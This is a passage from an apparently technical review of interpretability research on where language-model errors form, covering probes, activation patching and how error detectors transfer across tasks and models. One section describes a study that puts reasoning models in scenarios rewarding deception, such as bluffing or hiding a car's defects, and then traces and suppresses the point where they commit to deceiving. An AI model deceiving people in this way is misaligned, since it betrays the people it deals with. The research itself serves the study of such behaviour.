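Suppose feature A alone has an AUROC of 0.75 and feature B alone has 0.5, no better than chance, but A − B separates right and wrong answers perfectly. The best probe then gives the two features weights of equal size and opposite sign. If A belongs to layer 40 and B to layer 10, a coefficient map would show two equally important layers, although right and wrong answers differ only at layer 40. A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this if B's weight reduces the prediction loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

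*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a similar problem for hidden states. If the direction that represents truth is not at a right angle to another feature's direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the other feature. Marks and Tegmark prove that when data are unlimited and true and false statements have the same spread, the weights point in the direction of the difference between the two groups' averages, multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. This matrix is the table of how strongly each pair of features varies together.

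A good reply to the objection, then, is to undo the tilt by multiplying the weights by a covariance matrix. Haufe and colleagues recommend a conversion that does this, and in the example it gives 1 for feature A and 0 for feature B. Eusebi and colleagues have the data needed for this conversion, but their maps show the unconverted weights.

Their comparison of 100 matched pairs also averages absolute values, so it has the same problem as the maps. The four answers in the table can form four pairs, each with one wrong and one right answer. Across these pairs, feature A's contribution to the gap averages 3 in absolute size and feature B's averages 2.5, so both look important. When the signs are kept, the averages fall to 1 for A and 0 for B.

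If several layers contain near-copies of the same signal, the conversion would give all of them high values. That is more informative than a sparse probe's arbitrary choice among them, but the map would mark a wide range of layers without showing where in that range the error forms.

### Signals that come from another layer

The endpoint features can show a difference at a layer that did nothing different, as in the earlier three-layer example when the last update changes from (0, 3) to (3, 0). The ten distinct features give 30 values across the three layers, and seven of them change:

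| Feature | Layer | Last update (0, 3) | Last update (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction to final | 1 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Update to final | 1 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Orthogonal mass fraction | 1 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Update to final | 2 | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| Contradictory support | 2 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Consecutive cosine | 3 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Curvature | 3 | 0.29 | 1.71 |

Five of the seven features that change between the two paths are at layers 1 and 2, whose updates are the same in both. If right answers followed the first path and wrong answers the second, layer 1's direction to final would separate them perfectly. A reader of the map could conclude that the model commits to wrong answers too early, at layer 1, when the updates differ only at layer 3. An L1-penalized probe on the raw values would happen to favor layer 3, because the consecutive cosine and curvature change most. If all features were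 rescaled to the same spread, the seven would predict equally well and the penalty would not favor layer 3.

This objection doesn't apply to four of the features, including consecutive cosine and update-state alignment, because they don't depend on later layers. Three of these four have notable weights in the last quarter of the HaluSum map, so the map can still support the idea of an unusual late update. It can't support the idea of early commitment, which relies on direction to final, a feature that does depend on later layers.

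Even these four features cannot show where a difference begins. An MLP block computes its update from the residual stream, which contains everything that earlier MLP and attention blocks have written. An odd update at layer 40 may be the block's normal response to something an attention block wrote at layer 20, and the trajectory does not include attention updates. If a feature differs between right and wrong answers at layer 40, that shows only that the two computations have diverged by that layer.

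### When an error becomes readable

Many studies train a separate probe on each layer and look for the depth where errors become detectable. Sun and colleagues did this for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. On the addition steps in word problems, their error detectors had accuracy at or near chance until about layer 15. Accuracy then rose sharply and settled between 80 and 90 percent in the last layers. On plain sums, most detectors exceeded 90 percent accuracy.

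The rise in the probe's accuracy after layer 15 shows where the error becomes easy to read, but it doesn't establish that the error forms there. Sun and colleagues also trained small neural networks to read the digits of the two numbers from layer 5 in the plain sums, and these were 88 to 100 percent accurate. With a fixed prompt and no randomness in the output, the two numbers determine the model's answer and therefore whether it is wrong. So layer 5 already contains almost everything the error depends on, but a probe trained on about 550 examples can't work out from it whether the answer is wrong.

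The rise in probe accuracy may still show roughly where the error forms, because an error in a result probably arises while the model computes that result. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research that traces arithmetic results to the last MLP blocks, and the depth of the rise fits this. But the rise covers many layers, and probes on all the later layers also predict errors well, so it does not single out any one layer.

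A model can give a wrong answer while its layers still hold information about the right one. On the plain sums, half the model's answers were wrong, yet probes on the late layers predicted the first digit of the correct sum with more than 90 percent accuracy. Sun and colleagues think the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result rather than read a clean copy of it.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case in a task that requires no calculation. A prompt states that KEY1 is "apple" and, after some filler text, that KEY2 is "banana". After more filler, it asks for KEY1. The filler repeats the competing word twelve times. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right word only 20 percent of the time. Most of its errors were other words from the set of about 50 possible answers.

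The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer to identify the right word, and tested them on those errors:

| Filler length | Model's accuracy | Probe at the embedding | Probe halfway | Probe at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 20.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| 512 tokens | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 39.0% |

Chance is about 2 percent. Karim and colleagues conclude that the model has the right word but does not use it. The probe shows that the word is recoverable, but it uses its own weights, which the model doesn't have. The right word is in the prompt, so the low score halfway through the network doesn't indicate missing knowledge. More likely, attention brings the word to the last token only in the later layers. Probe scores across layers at one token therefore partly measure when information reaches that token.

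A strong signal from the trajectory probe in the last quarter of the network has at least three possible explanations, all compatible with the probe's weights. The late layers may cause the error, they may turn an earlier error into a form the probe can read, or they may be where information from other tokens arrives.

A detector can also learn how much to rely on each layer. In a master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) applied the same small network to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and trained a final step to weight the results. One version compared the layers' results with one another by cosine similarity before weighting them, and the other did not. Both had an F1 score of 0.79 on HaluEval, but the version with the comparison relied mainly on the middle layers, while in the other the weights grew with depth.

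Both patterns fit the common finding that the middle and late layers are the most informative, but Preiß warns that the plot "is no proof that these layers are useful." To test whether the layer weights are useful on other data, Preiß trained the detectors on one dataset and then on a second, either adjusting the weights again or keeping them frozen. The average F1 score on the second dataset fell from 0.72 without the earlier training to 0.66 with adjusted weights and 0.67 with frozen weights. The earlier training should have helped if the weights had captured where hallucinations generally show up.

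The version without the comparison step scored higher on datasets other than its last training set (0.47 versus 0.43), but these included the dataset it had trained on first. The rest of the detector also started from its earlier training, which may have caused the loss, and freezing the layer weights made a difference of at most 0.02. The test is therefore weak evidence against the weights, but it doesn't support the idea that they show where hallucinations form.

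### Changing the computation

If a layer causes an error, changing that layer should change the answer. Researchers can test this with activation patching, which Wiegreffe and colleagues used to find the layers that select an answer letter. The method copies a vector from one run of the model into another. If the second run's answer moves towards the first run's answer, the vector matters for the difference between the two runs.

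Marks and Tegmark used this method in 2023 on LLaMA-2-13B. Their prompt gave two solved examples and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second version replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which made the statement true. They copied hidden states from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE". Copying had a strong effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt.

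Copying an early hidden state at the city's name simply turns Chicago into Toronto, so the effect there doesn't show that the model is judging the statement at that point. A hidden state also combines the updates from all the layers so far, so copying it shows that the relevant information is present by that layer, but not which layer added it. Testing a single layer requires copying only that layer's update.

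Marks and Tegmark also tested whether a probe's weights point in a direction that the model uses. They trained probes on statements about cities and then turned to statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". At the end of each false statement, they added the probe's direction to the hidden states that had mattered in the patching experiment. They chose the length of the added vector so that, on the probe's own scale, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. The effect on the model's preference for "TRUE" was

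(preference after the change − preference before) / (preference for true statements − preference before)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence it has in true ones. They also subtracted the direction from true statements to make them look false.

| Model | Source of the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
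| LLaMA-2-13B | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Difference between averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Difference between averages | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects in the smaller model. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show whether its direction affects the model. The logistic regression's weak effect is consistent with it having adjusted its weights to cancel other features, although the two probes' effects were nearly equal in the larger model.

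A large effect doesn't prove that the direction represents truth, either. Marks and Tegmark computed another direction as a difference between averages, using text that contained no factual claims and varied only in whether its last word was likely. In the smaller model, this direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. They suggest that it works because true statements about Spanish words are also more probable than false ones.

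*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a model might form a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements in the training text, and false ones alongside false ones, separating the two helps to predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer model first memorized facts and only later separated true from false linearly. A model could therefore use the direction to continue a text without checking its own answers.

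### A causal claim without an intervention

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes a claim close to the one this section examines, describing hallucination in Gemma-2-9B as a sudden transition in layers 23 to 35 of 42. It also calls its detection method causal. To find these layers, Chen and colleagues convert each hidden state into sparse autoencoder features and compute its squared distance from the average for factual answers. The gap in this distance between hallucinated and factual answers grows from 5,862 at layer 23 to 121,245 at layer 35.

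Some of this growth may only reflect scale. The formula doesn't adjust for how much features vary at each layer, and hidden state vectors tend to get longer in deeper layers. If all feature values became 4.5 times larger between the two layers, squared distances would grow about twentyfold, even if hallucinated and factual answers were no easier to tell apart.

Within these layers, Chen and colleagues select 100 features with a score that estimates how much each one favors the wrong answer:

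score = activation × (effect on the wrong answer's logit − effect on the right answer's logit)

The effects are per unit of activation, so a feature with an activation of 2 that raises the wrong answer's logit by 0.3 per unit and lowers the right answer's by 0.1 per unit scores 2 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8. This score counts only the direct path from the feature to the output. For a feature at layer 23, it excludes anything the remaining 18 layers do in response, such as cancelling or amplifying the feature.

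A sparse linear probe on the selected features predicts hallucinations well. The researchers compared it with probes on 100 features from other sets of 13 layers, and with one on 420 features from the whole network. The table gives AUROC:

| Layers | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 23 to 35 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| First 13 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Last 13 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 13 at random | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| All 42 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

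The paper presents the better performance of layers 23 to 35 as evidence of genuine causal structure. But these comparisons change only the detector's input, not how the language model runs, so they show that the chosen layers are useful for predicting hallucinations, not that errors form there. The first 13 layers also predict hallucinations fairly well, which suggests that something relevant happens before layer 23. The paper reports no experiment that changes a layer or feature in the running model, and mentions such interventions only as a promising direction.

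Other researchers did intervene on features that predict errors, with mostly weak results. Suppressing Patel and colleagues' pure incorrectness features hardly changed accuracy, and Cavus and colleagues did not show that switching off H-neurons has more effect than switching off random neurons. These features differ from those in HalluSAE and the trajectory probe, but the results show how easily a feature that predicts errors well can have little influence on them.

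### The missing experiment

Eusebi and colleagues report no intervention on any layer. A patching test by Karim and colleagues comes closest to the experiment they would need. Each pair of prompts in that test had the same keys and values in the same positions and differed only in the filler, but the model answered one correctly and the other wrongly. In about 160 pairs for each of three models, Karim and colleagues copied a single layer's attention or MLP output from the correct run into the wrong one and measured how much of the right word's lead over its competitor this restored.

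| Model | Largest gain from an attention output | Largest loss from an MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +18% (layer 33) | −20% (layer 35) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +23% (layer 21) | −10% (layer 25) |
| Gemma-2-2B | +36% (layer 25) | −19% (layer 25) |

Karim and colleagues' results clearly support their conclusion that late attention restores the right answer, but not their conclusion that late MLP blocks corrupt it. Replacing the wrong run's MLP output with the correct run's made the wrong run worse. If the original output had caused the error, replacing it should have helped. The experiment also covers only the last eight layers, so it can't show whether they matter more than earlier ones.

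A test of the trajectory maps could use the same method, with these steps:

1. Collect pairs of prompts that contain the same question, which the model answers correctly in one and wrongly in the other. Changing the order of the wrong options would produce some pairs. The right answer must keep its letter, because otherwise the swap might simply import a different letter. The two answers should also have a similar MSP.
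2. In the wrong run, replace one layer's MLP update at the last token with the update from the correct run. Let the later layers respond, and measure how much of the right letter's lead returns. If the right letter is 2 logits behind in the wrong run and 3 ahead in the correct one, a swap that leaves it 1 behind has restored 20 percent.
3. Do the same at control layers with small weights on the map. They should be at a similar depth and have updates that differ about as much between the two runs, since almost any large change near the output will affect the logits.
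4. Reverse the swap, to see whether the wrong run's update produces an error in the correct run.

The researchers should choose the layers from the map on one set of questions and run the swaps on another. If the layers with large weights restored clearly more of the lead than the control layers, this would support the fourth premise for that model and dataset. If they restored no more than the control layers, the map would show only which layers the probe uses.

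In the three-layer example, the swap correctly identifies layer 3. Layer 1's update is the same on both paths, so swapping it changes nothing, even though the direction to final differs greatly there. Swapping layer 3's update moves the endpoint from (4, 1) to (1, 4).

Results from a real model would be harder to interpret. When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's contribution, the next layer often made a similar one, so swapping a single layer might have no effect even if that layer normally contributes to the error. Swapping several neighboring layers together would help detect this. The error may also form in attention or at an earlier token. MLP swaps at the last token might then have little effect at any depth, and the researchers would have to repeat the test on attention outputs and other tokens.

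The experiment would not need much compute. Patching each of Qwen2.5-14B's 48 layers in turn for 500 pairs would take 24,000 runs, and Eusebi and colleagues already ran each model on 50,000 questions to collect the features. Finding enough closely matched pairs would probably take more effort than running the swaps.

### Locating a commitment in the text

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can look for the sentence, rather than the layer, that settles the outcome. Merrill and Srivastava (2026) did this for deception in *The Point of No Return*. They put four reasoning models into five situations where a model can gain by deceiving someone, such as bluffing in a card game or selling a car with hidden defects. The rules of each situation determine whether the model has deceived, so nobody has to judge its intentions.

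They cut a piece of reasoning off at the end of a sentence, let the model continue from there 50 times, and count how many continuations end in deception. They repeat this at about 14 sentences per text, concentrating on the part where the deception rate changes most. They call a sentence a commitment juncture if the rate rises by more than 0.3 there. With 50 continuations on each side, a difference of 0.3 is about three standard errors.

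Suppose 10 of 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 35 of 50 after it. The rate rises from 0.2 to 0.7, so the sentence counts as a juncture. The rate before a sentence is the average of the rates after each sentence the model might write next, weighted by probability. A jump therefore means that this sentence made deception much more likely than the alternatives would have on average.

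Unlike a probe's weights, the result is evidence about causes, because it comes from fixing a sentence and observing what follows. The method doesn't require assuming that a signal arises where a classifier can read it. Human readers also recognized many of the junctures. The majority of readers predicted deception in 26 percent of cases when the text stopped just before the juncture, and in 79 percent when it included the juncture.

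However, the search found a juncture in only 16 to 58 percent of the deceptive texts, depending on the model. On average, the first juncture came 57 to 67 percent of the way through the reasoning. In the other texts, the rate either rose more gradually or jumped at a sentence that the search did not test. Many errors may likewise not form at a single point in the text or in the layers.

The same method could locate errors in any task with an answer key, by counting wrong answers instead of deceptive ones. It doesn't work for the multiple-choice answers that Eusebi and colleagues study, because the model writes only one letter, with no earlier reasoning to continue from. It also doesn't identify a layer. For that, Merrill and Srivastava use sentence-level patching, and report that changing fewer than 10 percent of the attention heads suppresses deceptive commitment, even in situations not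 used to select the heads. For errors in long reasoning, researchers could find the sentence after which wrong answers become likely and then test individual layers there.

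## Whether a probe carries over to other tasks and models

People will ask questions that differ from those in any training set, so a useful error detector has to work on those too. Transfer also matters for finding where errors form. If wrong answers about law and trivia come from the same fault in the network, a probe trained to detect errors in one subject should also detect them in the other. But successful transfer doesn't prove that the fault is shared, because a probe that detects topics unfamiliar to the model could also work on many tasks.

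The easiest test of transfer uses new questions from the training dataset. Harder tests use a different dataset of the same kind, a different kind of task, or a different language model. Eusebi and colleagues fit a separate trajectory probe for each model and dataset. These probes beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) in 41 of 45 cases, all of which tested only new questions from the same dataset. On datasets held out of training, the probe beat the MSP in only some cases.

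### Predictions and features can transfer separately

Two probes can use different features even if they detect the same signal. Suppose feature A signals errors in two tasks but also varies with prompt length (feature B) in the first and with topic (feature C) in the second. To cancel this noise, the probes subtract different features:

| Task | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
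| First | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The error signal in A is the same in both tasks, although three results suggest separate signals. The cosine between the two probes' weights is only 0.5, the probes share one feature out of three, and each probe would do worse on the other task because it doesn't remove that task's noise from A.

Predictions can also transfer between tasks whose probes share no features, as when Cavus and colleagues applied their web probe to biomedical questions.

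### Hallucination neurons in six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, ran the largest transfer test of hallucination neurons. They gave five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of six domains:

- General knowledge: trivia questions with free-text answers
- Law: choosing the right legal holding from five options
- Finance: labelling the sentiment of a sentence with one of three labels
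- Science: school questions with four options
- Morals: a two-way judgment about everyday behavior
- Code: deciding whether a piece of code has a security flaw

For each model and domain, they trained an L1-penalized probe on the contributions of all feed-forward neurons and then tested it on all six domains. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models:

| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
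|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morals | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The probe's average score is 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Guessing scores 0.5, so the probe loses 78 percent of its advantage over guessing when it is applied to another domain. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the loss as about 28 percent of the probe's discriminative power, but that figure doesn't subtract the score for guessing. The gap appears in all five models. The poor results on code don't explain it, because the averages without code are 0.82 and 0.59.

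Individual results are less reliable than the averages because some tests used as few as 26 answers. An appendix gives a second set of estimates for the within-domain tests. For Llama-3.1-8B on finance, the two estimates are 0.890 and 0.662, but the average over all 30 tests changes only from 0.783 to 0.793.

Probes transfer best between law and science, scoring above 0.84 in both directions in Mistral-7B. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains require structured logical reasoning. The answer format may be a simpler explanation, since these are the only two domains where the model chooses among lettered options. Asking the same questions with and without lettered options would help separate the two explanations.

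Some probes score far below chance on a new task. Nemotron-4B's code probe has an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually gives right answers a higher error score than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. But a probe that detects only which of two answers the model gave could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model answers "yes" half the time in both domains. Suppose also that 60 percent of its "yes" answers and 40 percent of its "no" answers are wrong on code, and that these percentages are reversed on moral questions. A probe that detects "yes" then has an AUROC of 0.6 on code and 0.4 on moral questions, without detecting anything about how errors form.

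The paper concludes that different domains involve different populations of neurons, but it doesn't report how many neurons the domains' probes share. Even within one domain, retraining with a different random seed changed many of the selected neurons, and the sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.47.

Vaddi and Vaddi also multiplied the activity of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models, using 200 held-out questions per domain. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, or about seven answers in 3,600, and no factor had a significant effect. They still warn that suppressing the wrong domain's neurons could increase hallucination, but they base this on the below-chance transfers, and the intervention results don't support it.

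Vaddi and Vaddi did not replicate Gao and colleagues' method exactly. They don't divide a neuron's contribution by the length of the whole block's output, and they keep the sign of the activation. They also tested for changes in accuracy, while Gao and colleagues tested for changes in compliance, so the intervention results can both be right.

Cavus and colleagues got much better transfer, with an average AUROC of 0.73 when they tested each of their three probes on the two datasets it wasn't trained on. But all three datasets consist of short factual questions, filtered to those the model always got right or always got wrong. The two studies are compatible if hallucination probes transfer between similar factual tasks but not from trivia to legal or moral questions.

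### Do different tasks have different error directions?

The results for hidden states are similar. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear error probes on three models' own answers to seven datasets, five of factual and reading questions and two of school mathematics. Probes for TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all test general knowledge, worked on one another's questions. Most other pairs transferred poorly, and the biomedical and mathematics probes rarely worked on other tasks. Orgad and colleagues had likewise found that transfer depends on the skills two tasks share.

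Azizian and colleagues also compared the probes' weights. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the cosine between two probes was below 0.5 for most pairs but above 0.7 for the TriviaQA and NQ pair. When they retrained the probes with an L1 penalty, most pairs shared less than 15 percent of their selected features, while the TriviaQA and NQ pair shared more than 30 percent. The L1 probes predicted errors as well as the original probes did, so the penalty didn't cause the poor transfer.

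The word "orthogonal" overstates how different the probe directions are. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and the cosine between random directions would be far lower. Pairs with higher cosines transferred better, but the cosine accounts for only about a third of the variation in transfer. The paper treats the difference in direction as the cause of the poor transfer, but different noise in each task could produce both, as in the example with features A, B and C.

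Training probes on several tasks did not make them carry over well to a new one. Probes trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly. The best weighted combination of the six separate probes also fell short, as did a larger model with 16 small neural networks and a component that chose among them. But a single linear probe trained on labelled examples from all seven datasets did almost as well as seven separate probes.

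A probe that fails on unseen tasks can let through too many wrong answers when it is used to decide when a model should abstain. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30 percent of wrong answers on a task outside its training data. With the default threshold, it accepted 34 percent on average, but about 70 percent on some tasks. Their most cautious method for setting the threshold reduced the average to 9 percent, but the probe then accepted only 24 percent of right answers.

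A direction found on one task can be useful on another even when the two tasks' directions differ. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares directions for correct answers on school science questions (ARC), biology exams and TruthfulQA in five models. No pair has a cosine similarity above 0.31. Yet in three models, applying the ARC direction to TruthfulQA gave accuracy 4.8 to 12.9 percentage points higher than choosing answers by log-probability.

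Changing the type of text can affect a probe's accuracy as much as changing the subject. Servedio and colleagues found low accuracy on the models' own answers even with classifiers trained on such answers, so poor transfer from template sentences can't explain it. Good results on prepared sentences therefore don't guarantee that a probe will work on generated text, even if it is newly trained on that text.

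### Evidence for a partly shared signal

An earlier study found better transfer by training on many more datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a probe for LLaMA2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA alone. It was 82.3 percent accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54.4 percent accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50. They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight, which belong to three kinds of task that were absent from the training data:

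| Method | Average accuracy on the eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression trained on TruthfulQA | 54.4% |
| Logistic regression trained on 41 datasets | 69.2% |
| Difference between averages, trained on 41 datasets | 70.5% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8% |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9% |

When the training data also included examples from the eight test datasets, logistic regression reached 79.1 percent. The probe trained without those examples kept about two thirds of that advantage over guessing. The variety of training datasets mattered far more than the number of examples from each, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

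This result is compatible with the poor transfer that Azizian and colleagues found after training on six datasets. Accuracy in the earlier study generally rose with the number of training tasks, so six may be too few for a probe to learn which signals the tasks share. However, Liu and colleagues supplied the answers themselves, taking wrong options from multiple-choice datasets and having GPT-4 write convincing false answers for many of the others. Their probe is therefore closer to a falsehood probe than to an error probe, and its transfer may partly reflect the style of the false answers.

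Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, avoided this problem by reading the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. For six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they averaged the hidden states for questions that the model went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong. The difference between the averages gives a direction w, and the score of a new hidden state h is

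score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. They chose the layer and computed the direction using only TriviaQA. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same questions using text embeddings from a separate OpenAI model, which contain nothing about the inner workings of the model being tested. These are the AUROC values, averaged over the six models:

| Test questions | Direction in hidden states | Classifier on question text |
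|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (word problems in mathematics) | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The text classifier outperforms the direction on TriviaQA but transfers badly, so the direction must reflect something about the model, not just the question's topic. The paper doesn't compare the direction with the model's token probabilities, which might transfer just as well.

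The trivia direction fails on GSM8K in every model, with an AUROC between 0.499 and 0.601. It works well on simple arithmetic, so the difficulty seems to lie in problems with several steps, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness have different directions. A direction trained on GSM8K itself predicts errors there reasonably well, so there is a signal for such problems that the trivia direction does not capture.

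The signal that transfers is probably familiarity. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" tended to score especially low. Among the birth years Mistral 7B gave correctly, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. A familiarity signal would help predict errors on many factual tasks, but it would miss errors based on well-known misconceptions and couldn't show where an error forms.

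### Features that survive a change of task

The features that predict errors best on familiar tasks are often not those that transfer best. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 sets of features under the same conditions. They divided seven datasets into short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes for Qwen3-8B on datasets that were not in their training data:

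| Feature | Same answer format | Different answer format |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio: attention to the prompt compared with attention to the answer | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state at the last token and layer | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| MSP, averaged over the answer | 0.585 | 0.571 |
| CoE-R: lengths and angles of steps between layers | 0.553 | 0.474 |

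The lookback ratio drops from the best score to near chance when the answer format changes, while internal variance hardly drops. Internal variance consists of only three numbers: the model's output entropy and two measures of how much the hidden states differ across layers. One of these measures, circular variance, is calculated by scaling each layer's average hidden state to length 1, averaging the resulting vectors over the layers, and subtracting the length of that average from 1. It is 0 if all the vectors point in the same direction and 0.29 for two vectors at a right angle.

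This is encouraging for trajectory features, which also describe how layers relate to one another. But CoE-R summarizes the path between layers too, and it does little better than guessing even when the format stays the same. The comparison is only rough, because CoE-R combines all the layers into one number while the trajectory probe keeps a separate value for each. The ranking of features also changed substantially in Gemma-3-12B, and the transfer results come from a single random seed.

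More complex probes generally transferred worse. Small neural networks improved results from the weaker features on familiar tasks but usually lowered performance on new ones. Most of the benefit of adding labels came from the first 128 to 256 examples. Label quality also mattered. On one set of science questions, labels based on word overlap agreed with a human judge about 55 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for labels from a language model.

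Srey and colleagues then trained probes on all seven datasets and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. For Qwen3-8B, the best of these probes had an average AUROC of 0.687 on the eight subject areas held out for testing, compared with 0.682 for output entropy, which needs no training. The results were equally close for Llama-3.1-8B, and the best untrained score was slightly higher for Gemma-3-12B. When the new task is very different from the training tasks, a probe may therefore predict errors little better than untrained measures of the model's uncertainty.

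### The right layer and the right labels

*Grounding Probes* tests the choice of layer and training data for a different problem, detecting claims that a source document does not support. In the four models that read replies they had not written, a probe on a layer near the middle had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.08 higher than one on the last layer. Averaging the hidden states over the whole reply raised AUROC by at least 0.07 compared with using a single token.

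Limiting the probe's flexibility was just as important. One probe that used all the hidden-state entries and the default penalty scored 0.9995 on its training data but 0.801 on test data. Compressing the entries to 512 numbers raised its test score to 0.894, and a carefully tuned penalty worked slightly better. Poor performance on new data can therefore come from overfitting as well as from differences between tasks.

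More labels did not make up for the wrong kind of labels. Probes trained on 15,090 human-labelled replies with their source documents scored 0.879 to 0.894. Probes trained on question-answering data without documents scored 0.642 to 0.723, although three of the four were trained on 428,619 examples. Other settings also differed, but probes trained on the smaller set still scored 0.08 to 0.21 higher after the researchers accounted for the largest of these differences.

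Even the well-matched probes transferred unevenly to HaluEval. Their AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. Their training data included summaries, so training on the same kind of task did not ensure good transfer. The trajectory probe's largest gains over the MSP were on HaluEval, and gains of that size may depend on labelled examples from the same dataset.

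### Using a probe with another model

A hidden-state probe usually won't work on an unrelated model, because the entries of the two models' hidden states don't correspond. Entry 17 in a Llama model has no particular relation to entry 17 in a Qwen model, and the vectors may have different lengths. A probe can work on a closely related model, though. Liu and colleagues applied their logistic regression probe, without retraining, to a fine-tuned version of the same model, and accuracy rose from 69.2 to 75.2 percent. The fine-tuning had taught the model to judge whether answers were true, which probably made the signal clearer.

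An observer avoids the problem because the probe always reads the same model. In *Grounding Probes*, one probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on replies from each of six models, including GPT-4. Leaving a model's replies out of the training data changed the score for that model by at most about 0.03. All six models date from 2023, so the probe might handle newer models' writing less well.

Srey and colleagues also ran claims written by Qwen3-8B through other models. A combination of three probes had an average AUROC of 0.673 using Qwen3-8B's own internal activity, 0.694 using that of the smaller Qwen3-4B, and 0.622 using that of Gemma-3-12B. Another model's activity can be as useful for detecting errors as that of the model that wrote the text. But that model's layers can't show where an error formed, because it formed in the model that wrote the text.

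Trajectory features could allow a more direct test, because they are defined the same way in every model. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B both have 28 layers, so a trajectory probe trained on one could run unchanged on the other. Eusebi and colleagues have already computed the features for both models on all five datasets, so the test would require no new runs of either model.
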